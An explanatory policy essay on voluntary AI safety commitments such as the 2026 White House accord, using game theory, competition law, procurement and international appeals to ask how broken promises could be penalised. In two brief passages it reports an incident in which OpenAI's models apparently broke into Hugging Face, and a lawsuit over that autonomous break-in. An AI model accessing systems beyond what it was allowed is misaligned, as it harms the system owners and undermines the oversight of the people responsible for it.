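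The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The early version may also have been somewhat useful as a model for legislation. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that it had much in common with a chemical accident law that Congress passed around the same time.

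### What carries over to AI

AI firms also share a reputation. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, every developer had to answer questions about its own tests. Careful firms therefore have a reason to want common rules, though careless firms also have a reason to use those rules to deflect scrutiny.

The White House accord of 2026 covers six firms, so it is closer in size to the nuclear industry than to the chemical association, with its 180 or so members, and a small group can monitor its members more easily. But no federal regulator backs the accord, and AI developers compete fiercely, whereas regulation had softened competition between nuclear operators.

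Reporters also pay far more attention to OpenAI than to most companies' emissions targets, so a missed public deadline would probably make the news. Outsiders would find it harder to detect an internal failure. King and Lenox could measure emissions only because a law required every large plant to report them in the same way. No such record exists for safety testing inside AI firms, so a study like theirs would be nearly impossible.

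Governments don't always keep their promises either. According to Tsinghua University's *Most developed countries struggle to meet their 2009 Copenhagen climate mitigation targets*, 19 of 34 developed countries did not fully meet the climate targets they set themselves for 2020.

### Why firms break promises they want everyone to keep

Suppose firms A and B each promise to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. The delay costs a firm $9 million in lost sales. It also prevents accidents that would scare customers away from AI in general, which is worth $6 million to A and $6 million to B. The table shows their gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with neither firm keeping the promise.

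| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A: +3, B: +3 | A: −3, B: +6 |
| **A breaks it** | A: +6, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both firms keep the promise, each gains 6 + 6 − 9 = $3 million. But whatever B does, A is $3 million better off breaking it, because A saves $9 million and loses only $6 million worth of safety. The same is true for B, so both firms break the promise, even though each would be better off if both kept it.

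Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this free riding and describes two related problems. The worst performers may join a scheme to benefit from its reputation (adverse selection), and firms may stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard). City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, describes collaboration between competitors as the biggest obstacle. Anthropic described a similar situation in June 2026, when it argued that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

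Repetition changes the calculation, since firms release new models all the time. Suppose each firm keeps the promise until it catches the other breaking it, and then stops for good. Let *w* be the weight a firm gives to the next release compared with this one, and *q* the chance that its rival discovers a breach. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Breaking it once brings 6 now and preserves the same future only if the rival doesn't notice, so keeping it pays when

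3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 6 + *w*(1 − *q*) × 3/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

If the rival notices every breach, a firm has to value the next release at least half as much as this one to keep its promise. That threshold rises to 91% if the rival notices only one breach in ten. Better observation therefore helps sustain the promise even if nobody imposes a fine.

The formula also shows how a race weakens a developer's reason to keep its promise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its next model will permanently decide the competition. It then gives later releases a weight of at most two-thirds, and its rivals would have to discover at least half of all breaches for it to keep its promise.

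Ending all cooperation is a poor punishment, because with six firms one cheat could lead the five honest ones to drop their safeguards. Penalising only the cheat would be better. In this example the penalty would have to exceed $3 million divided by *q*, the share of breaches that outsiders discover. That is $6 million if they discover half of all breaches and $30 million if they discover a tenth. Each firm could deposit the money in advance with an independent body.

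Firms can also make a promise conditional on what their rivals do. If firm A promises to wait 30 days only as long as firm B does, A no longer risks losing money release after release, and B knows that cheating would end the arrangement. Anthropic's current policy on delaying models depends on its competitors in a similar way. But one careless firm could free all the others from their promises. With a condition such as "as long as four of the other five comply", the promises would hold despite one cheat. The firms would still need a trusted way to check each other, or a rumour could end the agreement.

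### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. King and Lenox point out that American antitrust rules often restrict the penalties industry members can impose on each other. An agreement between OpenAI and Google to delay their models could also look like an agreement to restrict supply, even if both had good safety reasons. Agreeing on a test method or a reporting form is less risky, because the firms would still compete on price, quality and launch dates.

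The signatories of the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Under competition law, they could safely discuss how to test for biological risks, but they should not discuss prices or unannounced launches. If they want to coordinate delays or penalties, they would be wise to ask the competition authorities first.

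A simpler solution is for each firm to make its promise separately to an outside body, which keeps launch plans confidential and decides on any penalty. Similarly, the American film industry's trade association leaves ratings to an independent board, so studios do not judge their competitors' films.

### Levers short of an AI statute

Governments and businesses can already act on some broken promises without a new AI law.

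**Deceptive claims.** The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the commission could enforce the accord. It could easily pursue a firm that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor by 31 December, but would find it much harder to pursue one that said only that it "aims" to hire one. Enforcement also depends on officials being willing to act. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

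Securities law lets investors sue a company that misled them about something important to its value. This matters more once a developer sells shares to the public. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A false statement about safety tests could be expensive if the truth came out and the share price fell. But investors barely reacted to the missed emissions targets, and a broken promise to train teachers in Malawi would probably matter even less to them.

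Through public procurement, a government can put a dated commitment into a firm's contract and withhold payment if the firm misses it. It can also use this power against safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A firm that had promised to forbid certain uses might then have to break its promise or lose the contract.

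**Insurers, lenders and customers.** An insurer can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements after their premiums rose. AI is harder to insure because insurers can't easily see inside a model, and one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. A lender could raise the interest rate after a missed deadline. On a $10 billion loan for data centres, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost $25 million a year. Large customers have bargaining power too. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered such customers unlimited compensation for legal claims to keep their business. A bank or hospital group could ask for dated safety reports in the same contract.

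**Access to markets.** A government can allow firms to sell in its territory only if they keep a commitment. This usually requires a legal basis, such as an existing licensing rule for telecoms or medical software, and it works best when firms depend on that market.

### What a less-resourced country could use

For a country with few regulators, contracts are the most practical tool for holding firms to their promises. Regional blocs such as the African Union or the East African Community could strengthen several of the available tools.

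| Lever | Alone | Through a regional bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | Dates and penalties in every AI contract the government signs | Standard clauses for all members, and joint purchases |
| Consumer law | Action against false claims to its citizens, if the firm has an office or assets there | Shared evidence and a joint investigation |
| Access to the market | Weak, because the firm may simply leave | Stronger, because leaving would cost it many markets |
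| Licences for data | Training or computing time in return for health records or recorded speech | Common terms, so that firms can't play neighbours off against each other |
| Conditions on loans | A request to a development bank to include the commitment in a project it funds | The same conditions for every project of a regional bank |
| Securities law | Little beyond sending evidence to investors and foreign regulators | The same |

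Even a country with little power can get a firm to keep a promise if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the cost of keeping it. Suppose a health ministry pays $2 million a year for an AI service and withholds 10% until the developer delivers the results of safety tests in the local languages. The $200,000 is a tiny sum for OpenAI, but running the tests and writing two pages about them might cost even less. The same penalty would not persuade a firm to build a data centre, which costs far more.

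Joint action also has drawbacks, since members of a bloc may take years to agree and a government that badly wants investment may accept weaker terms than its neighbours. Standard contract clauses are a good place to start because a few ministries can adopt them and others can join later. Excluding a firm from the market is a poor first step because it would also deprive hospitals and schools of services they already use.

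### The dispute over binding rules

Supporters of the accord argue that voluntary rules can adapt as the technology changes. Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways and likes its flexibility, including the freedom it gives firms to choose their auditors. National Law Review adds that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed rules could soon be obsolete. These are good arguments against writing every test into a statute, but weaker ones against a legal duty to have an auditor, because that duty would not become outdated when a new model came out. Letting firms choose their auditors saves time, but they may shop for a lenient one.

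Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" and cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number could mean that the firms are looking hard for problems, but it also suggests that voluntary controls did not prevent the incidents.

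In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) wanted the first White House pledge to include target dates, independent audits, a role for civil society and agreed consequences for failure. They also wanted legislation, whatever firms promised voluntarily. The accord now has dates and a promise of audits, but it still has no agreed consequences, and evidence from the chemical industry suggests that this is the most serious omission.

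Even the Cato Institute accepts that a federal statute could help both consumers and industry if it replaced the differing state laws (Londono, 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*). Many critics of the accord would object to that condition, because a weak federal law could then remove stronger protection in California or New York.

The US government rejects global governance of AI, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation as well. The government has not refused all cooperation, however; Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined it in a statement in favour of AI growth. The dispute is therefore partly about who sets the rules and whether anyone outside the US government can enforce them against American firms.

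Other governments want stronger coordination. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, which Finland and Norway had organised. (Some headlines counted 22 countries because the list has 22 names, but two of the leaders are Finnish and one represents the Commission.) Kenya and South Africa signed, while the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains requests to three groups:

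- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

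Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. It also contains no deadlines, and its "mandatory" tests are part of protocols that companies would write themselves. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately didn't ask for a pause or slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the United Nations. He hopes that the United States and China will join.

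Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks this approach is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a treaty would take years, while Europe and the United States could already enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws. He would threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may test part of this idea. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law and argue that it is liable even if the model acted autonomously. Existing law may punish a break-in, but it will rarely require a firm to publish a test or train a regulator in Nairobi.

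On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and several companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a French attempt to bring governments and firms together. It is the seventh joint arrangement since 2023. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and be able to shut their systems down. BetaKit counts ten AI companies among the signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, but not Google or Meta.

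Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leader of Sierra Leone took part in the meeting without signing. The French presidency's announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain wants to continue the discussion when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would be an opportunity to add a timetable and sanctions.

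Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. The June memorandum on contracts makes this worry more concrete, because a government may use its power to punish broken safety promises against firms that keep theirs. A safer system of sanctions would list the penalties in advance, tie each to a specific dated promise, and let the firm appeal to a court.
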